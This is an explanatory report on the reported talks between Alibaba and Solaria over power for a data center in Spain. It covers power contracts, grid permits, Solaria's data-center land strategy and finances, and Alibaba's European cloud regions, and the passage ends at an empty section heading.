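# Alibaba's talks with Solaria about power for a data center in Spain

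## What was reported in October 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, has a large cloud business, renting out computing power from data centers in Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Solaria is a Spanish company that builds and operates solar plants and has more recently begun to offer sites for data centers. On 2 October 2026, Bloomberg reported that the two had held preliminary talks about power for a data center in Spain. A large data center runs day and night and can use as much electricity as several hundred thousand homes, so the choice of supplier and power lines strongly affects where it can be built. The issue is also political in Spain, where the government was then drafting a decree on data centers, which it approved on 20 November.

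### The report and its retellings

The later accounts of the talks all lead back to that one Bloomberg story. The fullest in English is by Stan (2026), in *Alibaba in early talks with Spain's Solaria over power*, for the technology news site The Next Web. A shorter one in Chinese, now財經's *阿里據報與Solaria洽談西班牙數據中心供電*, appeared on a Hong Kong financial news site. Between them they pass on these claims:

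- Alibaba and Solaria have held talks, which are preliminary.
- The information comes from people familiar with the matter, whom Bloomberg did not name.
- The data center would run on renewable power.
- A Solaria facility at Puertollano, a town about 240 km south of Madrid, is under consideration. (The two accounts differ on what kind of facility.)
- Alibaba has also approached other possible suppliers.
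- The plan is less advanced than the European projects that Alibaba had announced the week before.
- Both companies declined to comment.

Everything on this list except the refusal to comment depends on the unnamed people, and the refusal neither confirms nor denies anything. Other outlets repeated the story, but none of these accounts cites its own source for the talks, so the repetition does not make the story more reliable.

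Separate reports support some of the background. Three weeks earlier, Economía Digital's *Las chinas TikTok, Temu y Alibaba buscan centros de datos en España* (2026) described Alibaba as stepping up a search for data center capacity in Spain. Alibaba itself announced the European projects in the comparison. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Alibaba launches international data center push*, the company said on 23 September that within twelve months it would open its first cloud regions in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands and expand in Germany and France, among other places. (A cloud region is a geographic area in which a cloud company offers services from one or more data centers.) Spain was not on that list, which fits the claim that the Spanish plan was at an earlier stage.

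The Hong Kong summary does not give the data center's size, a price, a contract length or an opening date. Stan mentions 200 megawatts, but that is the size of Solaria's own data center project at Puertollano and does not indicate how much power Alibaba asked for.

### What is at Puertollano

now財經 places a Solaria generating facility at Puertollano and says only that the data center is in Spain. Stan first says the talks are about power "for a data centre at Puertollano". It later writes that "the plant under consideration" is there, which is consistent with either account.

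The disagreement may well come from the word "plant", which in English can mean a power station or a factory. Solaria has a former factory at Puertollano, where it made solar cells and now plans a data center. An earlier Bloomberg story about that project, carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star as *Solaria signs deal to build data centre with Japanese firm* (2024), placed the future data center "in one of Solaria's plants in Puertollano". If the 2026 story also mentioned a Solaria plant under consideration, a writer working in Chinese would have had to choose between the words for a power station and a factory, while a writer who knew of the data center project could easily have taken the plant to be the old factory. This is conjecture, and only Bloomberg's own sentence could settle it. The Hong Kong version seems a slightly better guide to that sentence because it is only a summary,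 whereas Stan mixes Bloomberg's claims with background on Solaria and the decree.

If Puertollano is where the electricity would come from, the location of the data center is unknown and could be anywhere in Spain. Alibaba would need a site and a grid connection from someone else, and Solaria might be only one of several electricity sellers. Solaria's own data center project would be unrelated to the talks.

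If the data center itself would be at Puertollano, Solaria would probably be providing much more than electricity, since the known project there is Solaria's. Europa Press' *Puertollano llevará al pleno bajada del IBI* (2026) reported that on 21 September, eleven days before the talks were reported, the mayor announced that the town council would take up Solaria's data center, an investment of 150 million euros. The timing makes this reading plausible but does not show that Alibaba was the intended customer.

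Both facilities could also be at Puertollano, with solar panels powering a data center next door. A few terms are needed to understand how these possibilities differ as business deals.

### Units, permits and contracts

A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which energy flows. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy that one megawatt delivers in one hour. A data center that draws a steady 200 MW therefore uses 4,800 MWh a day and about 1.75 million MWh a year.

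The megawatts quoted for a solar plant and for a data center are not directly comparable, because a solar plant's rating describes its output in full sun. In central Spain, a plant whose panels follow the sun produces about as much in a year as it would in 2,000 hours at full output. A 200 MW plant would therefore produce about 400,000 MWh a year, less than a quarter of what the 200 MW data center uses.

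Solar plants and large data centers need an access and connection permit to use the Spanish grid. In this permit, the grid operator allows the holder to use a stated amount of capacity at a stated point on the grid. The access part covers how much power the holder may feed in or take out, and the connection part covers the physical link. Permission to feed power in does not include permission to take it out, so owning a solar plant at Puertollano would not, by itself, entitle Solaria to draw grid power for a data center there.

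Permits can also lapse. *Solaria pierde dos proyectos tras su batalla con Redeia* (2026) reports that Solaria suffered a setback on two solar projects in August 2026, after Redeia, the group that runs Spain's high-voltage grid, declared their access and connection permits expired. For a data center developer in a hurry, a valid permit to draw a large amount of power may be worth more than the electricity contract, because many companies sell electricity but each substation has limited capacity.

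A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a generator on agreed terms. The two parties usually rely on the public grid for delivery. The solar plant feeds its output into the grid at one point, and the data center takes power out at another. Nobody can trace a particular plant's electricity through the grid, but the contract determines who pays whom.

Some PPAs only fix a price, with no delivery of electricity between the parties, and the data center buys its electricity from an ordinary supplier. If the agreed price is 40 euros per MWh and the market price is 60 euros, the generator sells into the market and passes the extra 20 euros to the buyer. If the market price is 15 euros, the buyer pays the generator the missing 25. Both sides end up with a price of 40 euros per MWh.

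A PPA's volume terms matter as much as its price. Under a "pay-as-produced" PPA, the buyer takes whatever the plant generates, which for solar means a lot at midday and nothing at night. Under a "baseload" PPA, the generator promises the same amount of power every hour, so a solar generator has to get night-time power from other sources. A hybrid PPA, in Solaria's usage, combines solar panels with battery storage, so some of the midday output can be delivered in the evening.

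### Three things "supplying power" could mean

The most limited deal the phrase could describe is a PPA with delivery through the grid. Solaria would commit to selling the output of a particular plant, or a fixed volume of power, for many years, and to building the plant if it did not yet exist. Alibaba would commit to a price and a volume over the same period. It would lose money on the contract if market prices fell well below the agreed price, and if the data center opened late, it would have to resell power it could not yet use. Alibaba would still need to get a building and a permit elsewhere. If it rented space in another company's data center, that company might sign the PPA instead.

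This meaning fits the Hong Kong account of Puertollano. It also fits the claim that Alibaba had approached other suppliers, because a buyer can compare PPAs and combine more than one for a single site.

Another possibility is a direct line, meaning a private cable from a solar plant to a nearby data center. Both would have to be at or around Puertollano, unless Solaria used a different plant. Solaria would dedicate the plant to one customer, and if that customer left, it could sell the plant's output to others only if the plant had a permit to feed the grid. Alibaba would commit its data center to one nearby supplier, and it would still need a grid connection for nights and dark winter days unless it paid for a very large amount of battery storage.

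Solaria has described something close to this. TaiyangNews' *Spain’s Solaria Energía Posts Record Growth In 9M 2025* explains that Solaria wants data centers to plug in to the infrastructure of its solar plants, and that its projects can supply them "directly" under PPAs. "Directly" could mean through a private cable, or only through a contract without a middleman.

The largest commitment would be to lease or buy a site with a grid connection, together with power. Solaria markets this package as Powered Land, which also includes electrical equipment and supplies the power under a long-term renewable contract. It has signed two such deals with the Spanish property company Merlin. The data center information site Baxtel describes the earlier one as covering a 225 MW data center with grid access and electrical infrastructure, plus a 15-year solar PPA for 445 MW. By the rule of thumb above, 445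 MW of panels would produce about 890,000 MWh a year, about 45% of what a 225 MW data center uses at full load. Even if the data center could use all of that output, the rest of its power would have to come from other sources.

*MERLIN Edged contracts Solaria for Madrid power access, solar power, BESS* (Kavanagh, 2026) reports that the later deal involves a 213 MW connection for a data center that would run on a hybrid PPA. Solaria claims that this is the first PPA in Spain to combine solar and batteries (TaiyangNews, *Solaria Beats 2025 EBITDA Guidance; Expands Data Center Portfolio*).

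In a deal of this kind, Solaria would have to keep the permit valid, build the electrical equipment and deliver a working connection by an agreed date. A delay would hold up the whole data center, whereas the buyer under an ordinary PPA would only have to buy power on the market for a while if the solar plant were late. Alibaba would be choosing a location. Once it had put up a building and filled it with servers, at a cost far above that of the electricity contract, it could not easily switch suppliers. If the data center is Solaria's project at Puertollano, the report most naturally refers to this kind of deal.

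Bloomberg's sources did not make clear which of the three the companies discussed. The talks were described as "preliminary", so the companies may not have chosen one yet, and Alibaba could have asked Solaria for more than one kind of offer.

### The share price

The news was out by 13:14 Madrid time on 2 October, when the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网 published a one-line flash, *阿里巴巴和Solaria就西班牙数据中心电源供应进行讨论* (2026). At 13:59 the news agency Europa Press reported in *Solaria se dispara un 7% ante posible negociación con Alibaba* (2026) that Solaria's shares had risen 6.8% on the news, which it rounded to 7% in the headline. The business magazine Revista Ejecutivos gave a much smaller figure for what looks like the same event in *Solaria sube un 1,07 % ante posibles conversaciones con Alibaba*.

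The two figures can both be correct. The 6.8% was recorded about three and a half hours before the Madrid market closed. The headline with 1.07% has no date or time, but it was online by Monday 5 October. The 1.07% could be from the first minutes after the news, before most of the rise. It could be Friday's closing figure, which would mean the shares lost most of their gain during the afternoon, or it could be from Monday's trading. Friday's closing price would decide between these. Without it, the 6.8% can be cited only as a gain during the day, not as the amount by which the report raised Solaria's value.

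The rise is also poor evidence about the talks, because most traders presumably knew only what Bloomberg had published. Their buying shows that they thought a deal with Alibaba would be valuable and found the story at least somewhat credible.

### The talks since 2 October

The latest known account of the talks is *Alibaba negocia el suministro eléctrico para un centro de datos en España*, published on 9 October 2026 in the Spanish edition of People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. It calls the data center "possible" and reports that the companies had reached no final agreement and that Alibaba had contacted other suppliers. It attributes all this to Bloomberg, so it probably repeats the state of the talks a week earlier and should not count as an update.

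Solaria made other news in the following weeks, including two stories whose headlines don't mention Alibaba. On 15 October, Economía Digital's *Solaria firma una inversión de 5.080 millones en Uruguay* (2026) reported that the company had signed an agreement to invest 5.08 billion euros in a 500 MW data center complex in Uruguay with its own 350 MW solar plant. Solaria's results for the first nine months of the year came out on 19 November. El Español's *Solaria gana 178 millones de euros hasta septiembre, un 26% más* (2026) led with the profit and attributed it to production and sales.

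That is mild evidence that the two had not signed anything by then. Because Solaria is a listed company, EU market rules let it stay silent about negotiations in progress but require it to promptly disclose a signed contract that is likely to move its share price. A contract with Alibaba would probably qualify, since the report of talks alone moved the price on 2 October. Solaria's silence doesn't show whether the talks continued, because the rules don't require it to disclose them. As of 5 December 2026, there is no known contract between Alibaba and Solaria, and it is not known whether either company has denied the talks or whether Alibaba has chosen another supplier.

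## How Solaria turned from solar farms to data center sites, 2024 to 2026

Solaria now expects much of its growth to come from selling land with permission to draw hundreds of megawatts from the grid. Far fewer companies could offer Alibaba such land in Spain than could offer it solar power. Solaria started in 2002 and at first made solar cells and panels. Since 2018, according to the credit rating agency EthiFinance Ratings (2026), it has concentrated on building and running its own solar plants. It launched a data center subsidiary in May 2024, and two years later its chief executive, Arturo Díaz-Tejeiro, told analysts that he meant to "change completely the business model of the old Solaria" (Solaria, *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

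### Low solar prices and scarce permits

Solar plants in the same country produce most of their power at the same time of day. As Spain built more of them, midday supply began to exceed demand, and prices in those hours fell to zero or below. Negative prices arrived in Spain in April 2024, according to Solaria's *Base Information Document for Incorporation* (2025), a memorandum for buyers of its short-term debt. A solar producer therefore worries less about the average price of electricity than about its capture price, the average over the hours when its plants are running.

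The memorandum describes two related problems. Grid operators increasingly order plants to cut output when the lines are full, which is called curtailment. Low prices also make buyers less interested in long-term PPAs, since they can get cheap power without one.

These problems showed in Solaria's sales. Its operating solar capacity grew from about 1.7 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW) in September 2024 to 3.1 GW at the end of 2025. Yet an analyst on the May 2026 call pointed out that first-quarter energy sales had grown by only 3.5 million euros in a year. Díaz-Tejeiro blamed the weather and the capture price, and said this was probably the worst moment for solar.

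Meanwhile, permits to draw power were becoming more valuable. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Grid connection* that Spanish data centers cannot use alternatives such as microgrids, which are open to some other consumers, so an access and connection permit is their main way to secure electricity. Data centers had requested about 8.7 GW of connections, but only around a quarter of that capacity had been granted.

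This scarcity makes land with a grid connection valuable. Investors in markets such as Madrid, Milan and Warsaw typically value it at 400,000 to 900,000 euros per MW, according to *Power policy*, a guide from the law firm Linklaters. At that rate, a 213 MW site in Madrid would be worth roughly 85 to 190 million euros. By comparison, Solaria's net turnover in the first nine months of 2025 was 130 million euros, according to its management report, *Informe de Gestión Consolidado* (2025).

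The Madrid valuation does not apply to all of Spain. According to Linklaters, land and power are plentiful in some parts of the country, and investors there often assume that a site will have little or no value at the end of its use. Puertollano, well away from Madrid, might be one of those places.

### How Powered Land works

Solaria's advantage is that it already has solar plants, and with them lines, substations and permits to feed in power. The Next Web's *Spain’s Solaria raises €300m to power data centres* puts its private network at about 1,000 km of lines and 97 substations. The company turns this into a data center site in roughly these steps:

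1. It picks a solar plant, either running or under construction, with land nearby.
2. It asks the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for permission to draw power there as well as feed it in.
3. It provides the electrical equipment that the data center will plug in to.
4. It sells the customer the connection together with a PPA for about twice as many megawatts of solar.
5. The customer puts up the building, fills it with servers and buys Solaria's power for as long as the site operates.

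The doubling in step 4 probably comes from a rule. Solaria told its lenders that a Spanish decree from 2023 lets it request up to half of a solar plant's permitted power for self-consumption, which it called "key in the data center business". Self-consumption means that a consumer uses power from a generator associated with it instead of buying everything from the grid. If half is the limit, a 100 MW data center needs 200 MW of solar, and Díaz-Tejeiro used those numbers as his example on the May call. The memorandum includes a warning that the authorities may not grant the full percentage.

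Self-consumption also helps Solaria get a better price. The customer avoids taxes and other charges on a normal electricity bill, and the two companies can share the saving. If the saving were 15 euros per MWh, for example, Solaria could charge 7 euros more than under an ordinary PPA and the customer would still be 8 euros better off. Solaria has not disclosed the real amounts. This price advantage also makes it more likely that Solaria means a physical link when it talks about supplying data centers "directly".

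The arrangement is attractive to Solaria because the customer cannot easily leave. The standard PPA runs for 15 years, Díaz-Tejeiro said, but the customer must extend it after that, because a data center that ends the PPA loses its grid connection. Prices usually rise with inflation. Díaz-Tejeiro called it "the perfect deal for us". Under these terms, a tenant such as Alibaba could not take the site from Solaria and later look for cheaper electricity elsewhere, so it would want to negotiate hard over how the price is set after year 15.

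Díaz-Tejeiro also described Solaria as "fully booked", saying all of its generation would go to data center PPAs. That was a forecast, but EthiFinance Ratings estimated in April 2026 that PPAs already covered 75% of installed capacity. With 3.1 GW installed, that would leave less than 800 MW free. Under the two-to-one rule, this could supply data centers totaling just under 400 MW. A large new customer would probably depend on plants that Solaria had not yet finished.

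### From 155 MW to 3.4 GW

When Solaria launched the data center subsidiary in May 2024, it had 155 MW of grid connections and had requested another 860 MW, as Data Center Dynamics' *Spain's grid operator gives Solaria green light for another 225MW data center* recalls. It did not disclose where they were. Its management report for 2025 then lists five confirmations from Red Eléctrica:

- 13 February: 213 MW in southern Madrid
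- 25 February: 225 MW in the Basque Country
- 17 March: 130 MW in the Madrid region
- 18 March: another 225 MW in the Basque Country
- 20 May: 250 MW in "central Spain"

Together these total 1,043 MW. In each case, Red Eléctrica confirmed that access and connection were feasible, a step that normally comes before the permit.

In November 2025 Solaria presented a new European data center platform with about 3.4 GW of secured grid power on 400 hectares of land, according to BeBeez's *Solaria launches European data center plaform, inks 15-year PPA with Merlin* (2025). The company had reportedly requested 5 GW more. It had also hired the bank Goldman Sachs to find a financial partner for the platform, ideally before the summer of 2026. In May 2026 Díaz-Tejeiro said he was negotiating several joint ventures but would not discuss any that Solaria had not signed.

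Most of the 3.4 GW is outside Spain. The Next Web gives 1.4 GW for Italy and 1.2 GW for Germany, which leaves 0.8 GW for the other countries, led by the UK. TaiyangNews gives 0.6 GW for the UK and lists the remaining 0.2 GW as a second entry for Germany, apparently a mistake for Spain. If so, Spain's share is about 6%.

The 200 MW figure is far below the 1,043 MW that Red Eléctrica had confirmed by May, possibly because the platform leaves out Spanish sites that Solaria had already sold or was about to sell. Merlin took 438 MW in its two contracts, and The Next Web mentions a third deal, for 500 MW, in late negotiations. Subtracting both from the Spanish total leaves roughly 100 to 260 MW, depending on whether the original 155 MW is counted separately. That range includes 200 MW, but the match could be a coincidence, since nobody has reported where the third site is and some of the confirmations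 may never have become permits.

The 3.4 GW figure is a poor guide to how much capacity Solaria could offer a company that wants to build in Spain. Solaria's unsold capacity there may be only a few hundred megawatts, and one large customer could take all of it.

About 97% of Solaria's installed generating capacity is in Spain, according to EthiFinance Ratings, so the company has no large network of its own plants to build on in Germany and the UK. In those countries it is closer to an ordinary developer that has obtained grid connections, and the memorandum acknowledges that its experience and advantages in Spain may not fully transfer to new markets.

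### The former factory at Puertollano

Solaria's first announced data center project began with the old solar cell factory at Puertollano rather than a solar farm. The factory still had its clean rooms, the dust-free halls where cells are made.

In September 2024, at an event in the town, Solaria and the Japanese technology company Datasection announced that they would develop an AI data center there. According to Data Center Dynamics, the agreement covered the supply of up to 200 MW and the use of up to 100,000 square meters of Solaria's industrial buildings. The first phase would use 40 MW and fill all the clean rooms with racks from the American company Super Micro containing Nvidia's AI chips. Darío López, then Solaria's chief executive, promised more than 100 jobs and an investment of almost 500 million euros in this phase. The racks were to arrive "in the coming months".

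There is no known report that they did, or that the companies ended the agreement. The later evidence suggests that it stalled:

- BeBeez's November 2025 article, a repost from Data Center Dynamics, repeats the 2024 announcement as background and mentions no progress.
- EthiFinance Ratings, which had access to private information from Solaria, described the two Merlin contracts in April 2026 as the data center agreements published so far, with no reference to Datasection.
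- Díaz-Tejeiro spoke at length about data centers on the May 2026 call without mentioning Puertollano or Datasection.

Work could still have continued quietly. But an operating 40 MW AI data center would have been Solaria's best advertisement for its new business, and it is hard to see why the company would have left it out of a call with investors.

The grid connection is also uncertain. In 2024 Solaria had permits for 155 MW at undisclosed sites, and the 250 MW "in central Spain" could also include Puertollano, but neither has a known link to the factory. Even in full sun, the solar panels on the factory's roof would supply only 640 kilowatts, under 2% of what the first phase would have needed.

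The project was in the news again in September 2026, when the mayor was taking the 150 million euro data center to the town council. The Europa Press headline mentions it alongside a cut in the local property tax, but it is unclear whether the cut was meant for Solaria or for property owners in general. The outcome of the council session and the name of any tenant are also unknown.

In 2024, the first phase alone was expected to cost almost 500 million euros, but in 2026 the project's cost was given as 150 million. No source explains the difference, but there are a few possible reasons for it.

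The two sums may cover different things. The 2024 plan included racks of Nvidia chips, and the computing equipment in an AI data center usually costs more than the building. A town council deals with buildings and land, so the 150 million euros may cover only Solaria's part, with the tenant paying for its own servers. For 40 MW, that would be 3.75 million euros per MW, which is low for a complete new data center but plausible for converting existing halls.

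Or the project may have shrunk. The 2024 figures work out to 12.5 million euros per MW, and at that cost 150 million euros would pay for only 12 MW. The project could also be one stage of a larger one.

The first explanation seems the most likely, because Solaria now supplies the site and the power and leaves the servers to the customer. If so, the data center could be as large as the one planned in 2024 despite the lower sum. The council's documents would presumably settle the matter by giving the project's power in megawatts.

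### The two Merlin contracts

Solaria's only known customer for Powered Land is Merlin, a property company that first announced plans for data centers in 2021. Merlin rents space to others, so a cloud company could use Solaria's power at a Merlin site without signing anything with Solaria.

The contracts are similar in size:

| | November 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 225 MW | 213 MW |
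| Probable location | Basque Country | Madrid region |
| Solar PPA | 445 MW | 426 MW |
| Reported length of solar PPA | 15 years | 40 years |
| Storage PPA | None reported | 600 MWh for 10 years |

BeBeez's *Solaria and Merlin sign 213MW solar energy deal* (2026) gives the Madrid location. The Basque location is inferred from the size, which matches the connections that Data Center Dynamics' *Spain's grid operator gives Solaria greenlight for two data center projects* and the management report place in the Basque Country. In both contracts the solar capacity is almost exactly double the grid connection, as the self-consumption rule would suggest.

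Sources differ on how long the solar PPAs last. EthiFinance Ratings and The Next Web give 40 years for the whole 871 MW. The reports from November 2025 give 15 years for the first 445 MW, as does Quartr's *Solaria Energía y Medio Ambiente (SLR) CMD 2025 summary*, which covers Solaria's presentation to investors that month. For the second contract, BeBeez and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Solaria shines in Madrid, accounts above expectations and major contract with Merlin* give 40 years.

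So the first contract was most likely for 15 years when the companies signed it, and the second for 40. The later sources may have applied the second contract's term to both. Solaria and Merlin may also have extended the first contract, and EthiFinance Ratings may have known this from private information. No known published filing by Solaria settles the question. The difference may matter little in practice, because Díaz-Tejeiro said the customer has to keep extending the PPA to keep its connection. The length would mainly affect how long the agreed price terms last.

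The 600 MWh of storage would run a 213 MW data center at full load for just under three hours. That helps in the early evening, but the data center would need other power sources for most of the night, which matters for the decree's hourly rule.

Neither site was close to running on Solaria's power in May 2026. Díaz-Tejeiro hoped to connect the Villaviciosa solar complex, which is tied to a Merlin PPA, in the first half of 2027, and said the data center itself still had to be built. The contracts show that Solaria can find a buyer for connected land, but the company has not yet shown that it can deliver a working site on time.

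### Batteries

Díaz-Tejeiro wants to add batteries to all of Solaria's plants. Batteries let the company store midday power and sell it in the evening, when prices are higher, and they make its power more useful to data centers.

Solaria's largest known battery purchase is 1,102 MWh for six projects in Spain, at a cost of more than 80 million euros. Solaria announced it on 3 September 2025 and planned to bring the batteries into use gradually from that December. It had bought 260 MWh for about 20 million euros in April 2025, and Enerdata's *Solaria secures approval for 1.1 GWh of BESS* (2026) mentions another 516 MWh. The three add up to 1,878 MWh, the same total that EthiFinance Ratings gives, which it says cost 150 million euros.

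By February 2026 Solaria had environmental approval for nearly 3,000 MWh of batteries in Spain, including 780 MWh at its 710 MW Garoña solar complex. But TaiyangNews reported that it had connected only one 72 MWh battery during 2025, and EthiFinance Ratings puts the first installation at 44 MWh. Solaria aims to have 4,000 MWh of batteries in Spain and Portugal by the end of 2028, along with 500 MW of wind power, for 770 million euros. Wind would help supply data centers because it also blows at night.

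Estimates of how soon the batteries will pay for themselves differ. Díaz-Tejeiro told analysts that Solaria would recover its investment in less than three years. A broker's assessment of the 1,102 MWh purchase, published as The Corner's *Solaria to install 1,100 MWh of batteries in Spain*, put the full cost at 83,000 euros per MWh, or about 91 million euros in total, and the added yearly earnings at 11 to 13 million. At that rate, Solaria would need seven or eight years to recover the cost. The broker still considered the purchase good news, because batteries had become cheaper than it had assumed.

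The two estimates are eight months apart and may assume different evening prices, but this can hardly explain all of the gap. The payback period also matters to data center customers. If batteries paid for themselves in three years, Solaria could include a lot of storage in a PPA at little extra charge. With a payback of eight years, the customer would probably have to pay for the storage.

### Shares, profits and debt

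Building all this takes more money than Solaria earns. EthiFinance Ratings calculated that the company spent 260 million euros more on operations and investment in 2025 than it took in.

In April 2026 Solaria sold shares worth 299.88 million euros to large investors at 24 euros each. Investors asked for 6.7 times as many shares as were on offer, The Next Web reported. About 180 million euros came from new shares, and the other 120 million came from shares Solaria already owned, having started to buy back its stock in June 2025. The company intends to spend the proceeds on data center sites and batteries.

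The rating agency was less impressed than the investors and had lowered Solaria's credit rating from BBB+ to BBB on 14 April, about two weeks before the sale. Solaria itself requests this rating. The agency's two main reasons were that debt was higher than expected and that a growing part of the business was infrastructure services, whose income it considers less secure than power sales at contracted prices. Solaria argues almost the reverse, that data centers make its income more predictable.

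Solaria reported EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) of 266 million euros for 2025 and announced that it had beaten its target. EthiFinance Ratings counted 210 million and concluded that the company had missed the 250 million forecast. Almost all of the difference is a 54.5 million gain from Generia, Solaria's land company. Solaria had sold half of Generia to the investment firm Stonepeak at a price that valued the whole company at 250 million, and booked a gain on the half it kept. The gain may be justified, but it brought in no cash and will not recur.

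Solaria's profit rose 52% to 124.9 million euros in the first half of 2026, which El Español's *Solaria gana 124,9 millones de euros en el primer semestre* (2026) attributed to the takeoff of the data center business. EBITDA was 210.1 million euros, 64% of the full-year target, according to Estrategias de Inversión's *Solaria dispara un 52% su beneficio* (2026).

Solaria made a profit of 178 million euros in the first nine months of 2026, up 26%, according to El Español. Subtracting the first half leaves about 53 million for the third quarter, about 11% less than the 59.6 million in the same quarter of 2025, so all of the year's growth came before July. Two days before the results, Revista Inversión's *Solaria: más electricidad, menos beneficio* (2026) had predicted this pattern, saying that lower infrastructure sales and the cost of expansion would hide better electricity sales.

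Net debt was 1,401 million euros at the end of September. It had been 1,517 million in March, according to Quartr's *Solaria Energía y Medio Ambiente (SLR) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Debt fell by 116 million while Solaria raised 300 million from shares, so most of the new money had already gone to other uses, presumably construction and batteries.

### Lost permits and a plan for Uruguay

The permits the strategy depends on can also expire. The two solar projects whose permits Redeia declared expired in August 2026 had a combined capacity of 988 MW, almost a third of what Solaria had in operation at the end of 2025. If the self-consumption rule applied to them, they could have supported up to 494 MW of data centers, more than both Merlin sites. It is not known whether Solaria had planned any there. Prospective tenants therefore have reason to check a permit's deadlines before paying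 for the land.

Solaria's largest data center plan so far is the 5.08 billion euro complex in Uruguay that it announced in October 2026. Economía Digital puts its size at 500 MW, while other accounts put it at more than 700 MW. The accounts may be counting different stages, or the higher figure may include part of the 350 MW solar plant.

Solaria cannot pay for this alone, so partners or customers would have to supply most of the money. The sum is about 1.8 times the company's market value in mid-April and twice its planned investment for 2026 to 2028. Solaria does have experience in the country, where it already runs solar plants that sell power to the state electricity company.

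In Spain Solaria sells two megawatts of solar for each megawatt of data center, but the 500 MW Uruguayan complex would have only 0.7, or 350 MW of panels in total. By the same rule of thumb as for central Spain, those panels would cover about a sixth of the electricity the complex would use at full load. This supports the idea that the two-to-one ratio comes from Spanish rules and not from the technical needs of data centers.

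### What investors like and what they doubt

Solaria's main advantage is that it can offer grid capacity it has already secured, while connections are in short supply. A developer starting from nothing may wait three to five years for one in Germany, Ireland or the UK, according to The Next Web. Each sale also gives Solaria a buyer that pays more than the market price for its solar power. The company expects 700 million euros of revenue from data centers over five years, and its Spanish contracts alone cover 80% of its infrastructure revenue target. In March 2026 the bank RBC raised its forecasts of Solaria's earnings for 2026 to 2028 by about 14% on average after including data centers and batteries.

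Data centers could also help Solaria's solar farm business recover. They use power at midday as well as at night, so enough of them would raise the price of solar power. Díaz-Tejeiro thinks about 20 GW of new demand could change Spanish power prices completely, though he expects this to take at least three or four years.

Other analysts were more cautious. In February 2026, a broker's note in The Corner's *Solaria’s Q4 figures could reflect 4% year-on-year decline in production* (2026) recommended buying the shares but valued them at 16 euros, a price they had already passed. Solaria's plan for 2028 implied EBITDA 42% above the broker's forecast, probably because of data centers. The plan's EBITDA targets rise steeply, from 331 million euros in 2026 to 456 million in 2027 and 521 million in 2028, according to TaiyangNews.

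It is hard to judge from outside whether Solaria's data center income will last. The company booked more than 40 million euros of infrastructure revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Some of it came from the 2025 Merlin agreement, although that data center was not yet using any electricity, so at least part of the money must be for the connection and equipment. Solaria can sell each connection only once, so such income will continue only if it keeps obtaining permits and finding customers.

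On the May call, a UBS analyst asked whether the income was recurring. Díaz-Tejeiro answered that it was "more than recurring", because far larger amounts would follow. But he was predicting new sales, which doesn't show that the existing contracts will keep paying at the same rate. He declined to give a profit margin for the business until the investor day. The weaker third quarter is consistent with irregular income, but one quarter is limited evidence.

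PPA income, by contrast, should last for decades once the sites are running, so the timing of construction matters. On the same call, an analyst noted that some solar plants due in 2026 would start only in 2027, and Díaz-Tejeiro replied that this was "not critical". That may be true of a plant that sells midday power at low prices, but a delay would matter more if a data center customer were waiting for the plant.

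A contract with a global cloud company like Alibaba would ease some of these doubts, since Solaria would no longer depend on one Spanish buyer. Díaz-Tejeiro confirmed in May that Solaria was also discussing a role in Spain's planned AI gigafactory with the government and the project's partners. The gigafactory would be a very large data center with public support.

### The investor day

In May, Díaz-Tejeiro announced that Solaria would present new contracts, new partners and higher earnings targets at an investor day in London in the second half of the year. In September, El Español reported that the event was planned for November.

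As of 5 December 2026, there is no known report that the event took place or announcement that Solaria postponed it. Solaria published its results on 19 November. In 2025 it published its nine-month results and met investors in London on the same day, but that doesn't establish that it did so again in 2026. Solaria is also not known to have said anything about Puertollano in November, so the tenant, size and grid connection of the project there remain unknown.

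## Alibaba's data centers in Europe and its search for capacity in Spain

Alibaba runs cloud regions in four European cities and opened two of them in 2026. It has not announced one in Spain, so the best evidence of what it might want there comes from news reports and from how it entered other countries.

### From Frankfurt to Amsterdam

Alibaba Cloud announced a German data center in November 2016, along with sites in Dubai, Japan and Australia. It entered Europe through a partnership with the telecom company Vodafone, according to Fortune's *Alibaba’s Cloud Services Are About to Get a Lot Bigger Outside China* (2016). The four sites were part of a billion-dollar program to win business from Amazon and Microsoft. One forecast at the time put Alibaba Cloud's share of the world market at 7.8%, compared with a combined 69.1% for Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Google's parent company.

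London followed in 2018, and Alibaba then added no European region for almost eight years. In September 2025, Alibaba Cloud (2025) announced that it would open its first data centers in France and the Netherlands. The French region opened in Paris in June 2026 with two availability zones, according to *Alibaba Cloud Expands European Footprint with Two Availability Zones in France* (2026), a company release carried by Asia News Network. An availability zone is one or more data centers with their own power and network, so that a failure in one zone does not stop the others. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Alibaba Cloud's European push continues with first public cloud region in the Netherlands* that the Amsterdam region opened on 29 October with two data centers.

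| Region | First announced | Status at the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (Frankfurt) | November 2016 | Open, expansion planned |
| UK (London) | 2018 | Open |
| France (Paris) | September 2025 | Open since June 2026, expansion planned |
| Netherlands (Amsterdam) | September 2025 | Open since 29 October 2026 |
| Finland | September 2026 | Planned by September 2027 |
| Turkey | September 2026 | Planned by September 2027 |

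Amsterdam was Alibaba's fourth new region outside mainland China in 2026, after Malaysia, France and Brazil, according to TMTPost's *阿里云荷兰地域正式开服*.

Alibaba announced the Dutch region in September 2025 and again in September 2026, when it was five weeks from opening. The 2026 list therefore included both a nearly finished project and newer ones. Spain was not on it, which suggests that a Spanish region was unlikely to open before late 2027, though Alibaba could still add one to its plans.

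Alibaba opened its Paris data center nine months after first announcing it, and its Amsterdam data center after thirteen months. Since new grid connections can take years, Alibaba probably rented space in buildings that were already connected. It could also have prepared for years before announcing the data centers.

A company that rents data center space usually doesn't need to talk to a power producer, because the landlord already has a grid connection and can arrange the electricity. The reported talks with Solaria suggest that Alibaba was considering a larger project in Spain, or a site of its own. But Spain's draft decree would have required large data centers to use renewable power, so even a tenant had some reason to look for a supplier.

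### The target of 20 GW

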